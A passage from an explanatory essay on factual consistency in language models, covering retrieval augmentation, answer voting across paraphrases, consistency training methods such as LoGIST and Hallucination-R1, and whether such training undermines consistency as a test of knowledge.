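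A model that gives in to misleading context may still know the fact. Xu and colleagues based part of their test on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people also conformed when everyone around them gave a wrong answer. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answer, the drop on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8 to 16.0 points, so the model must still have had much of the information it needed.

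A low S doesn't show this either. Someone may know from a quiz that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso and know nothing else about the city. Correct answers to related questions are evidence that an answer is more than a lucky association, but someone can know a single fact without being able to give them.

### How to make a model more consistent

Letting a model look up documents is one way to raise its consistency without changing its weights. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, tested Atlas, a small model that reads retrieved Wikipedia passages before answering, on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel. Pairs of answers agreed 74% of the time with the passages and 60% without them. Accuracy rose from 41% to 80%, and the share of facts Atlas got right in every wording rose from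 24% to 42%. Atlas had not been adapted to work without documents, which may exaggerate the gain. Since the weights were the same in both cases, the improvement is not evidence about the knowledge stored in them.

A model can also reword a question several times and take its most common answer. This method is related to the self-paraphrasing that slightly improved most models' accuracy in Faghih and colleagues' study. If the model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of five wordings correctly, the majority answer will be right about 84% of the time. If the chance is 30% and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority answer will be right only about 16% of the time. Voting makes the final answer more predictable in both cases, but it improves accuracy only in the first.

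Other methods train the model. *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* (Yadla, 2026), a workshop paper, adds a penalty to ordinary training when a model's internal states differ between logically equivalent prompts. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the penalty lowered the contradiction rate by 19–20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy stayed about the same.

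If a model's answers become more consistent but no more accurate, some of the newly consistent answers must be wrong. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, so that every contradictory pair contains one right and one wrong answer. If 20 out of 100 pairs stop contradicting themselves and accuracy stays the same, ten of them must have become right in both versions and ten wrong in both.

Liu, Dong and colleagues used a method called LoGIST to make a model's answers much more consistent, but accuracy rose only slightly. LoGIST converts each reasoning problem into a diagram of its logical structure and feeds a numerical summary of the diagram into the model. Equivalent versions of a problem produce the same diagram. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only on rules of the form "if A, then B" and tested it on kinds of rewriting absent from training. With one training method, LoGIST cut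 disagreement between answers to the original problems and to a mixed set of rewritings from 30.6% to 13.9%. Accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 61.8% to 64.2%, and accuracy on the originals hardly changed (71.0% without LoGIST, 70.8% with it). If every disagreement was between a right and a wrong answer, the share of problems the model got right in both versions rose from about 51% to 61%, and the share it got wrong in both rose from about 18% to 26%.

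Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, train on paraphrases that cause errors. A small model learns to write them and is rewarded only if a judge model decides that the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning and that another model now answers it wrongly. The reward is larger for paraphrases that differ from the small model's other attempts. Even GPT-5, from 2025, wrongly answered at least one of five such paraphrases for 26% of the SimpleQuestions items it had first answered correctly.

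The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions items. They tested it before and after fine-tuning on up to eight paraphrases of each question, written by their own generator and by other models.

| Questions | Paraphrases by | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
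| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The strict score rose while the lenient score fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more consistent on facts it could already give, rather than learning new ones. The lenient score could have fallen because the model makes fewer lucky guesses, or because it can no longer recall some facts it used to give for only a few wordings. A tester can't tell which from these scores, but could find out by checking whether the model still completes the original passages about the lost facts, as in Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding.

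### Whether training for consistency spoils the test

Someone who thinks that knowledge requires the same answer in every wording can welcome training that makes a model's answers consistent. On this view, knowing a fact means having a stable disposition to answer correctly, however the model acquired it. Children learn multiplication tables by drill, and we still say they know that 7 × 8 is 56.

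A critic can reply that inconsistency was useful because it exposed answers based on little knowledge. Training for agreement can remove this sign without supplying the missing knowledge. It may also make errors stable, as the estimates for LoGIST suggest. Xu and colleagues developed a method that trains a model to keep its answer when the surrounding text changes. It roughly doubled accuracy under misleading context, from 30.9% with training on rewordings of the fact to 60.6%, but they warn that it could also protect false information against correction.

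Consistent wrong answers are a problem for anyone who uses consistency in place of an answer key. They don't refute the strict view, which never counted false answers as knowledge. The real disagreement is over whether answers count as knowledge when training has made them both consistent and correct.

A tester could check whether consistency training creates knowledge by leaving whole kinds of query out of the training. Suppose a developer trains a model to give consistent answers to English paraphrases of questions about Oasis's first gig and many other facts. The tester then asks about the same facts in French, in true-or-false statements, and in related questions, such as whether Oasis first played in Manchester. If the training created knowledge, the model should improve on these queries too. If it only taught the model to give a fixed answer to familiar kinds of rewording, the gains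 should mostly be limited to English paraphrases.

Training on one fact can't supply other facts that the model never stored, so before asking the related questions, the tester should check that the model can correctly answer which city the Boardwalk was in. A control group should receive the same amount of training on the facts in a single wording, because extra training alone might improve the answers.

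The published results are only partial evidence that consistent answers show knowledge. Hallucination-R1's gains carried over to other writers' paraphrases and to PopQA, which was not in the training data, but the test questions were still paraphrases. LoGIST reduced inconsistency on logical forms absent from training, which is closer to what a test of logical invariance requires. However, the model received a summary of the same diagram for each equivalent version, so the conversion to a diagram had already partly identified the versions as equivalent. A fairer test would be to check whether the answers still agree without the diagram.
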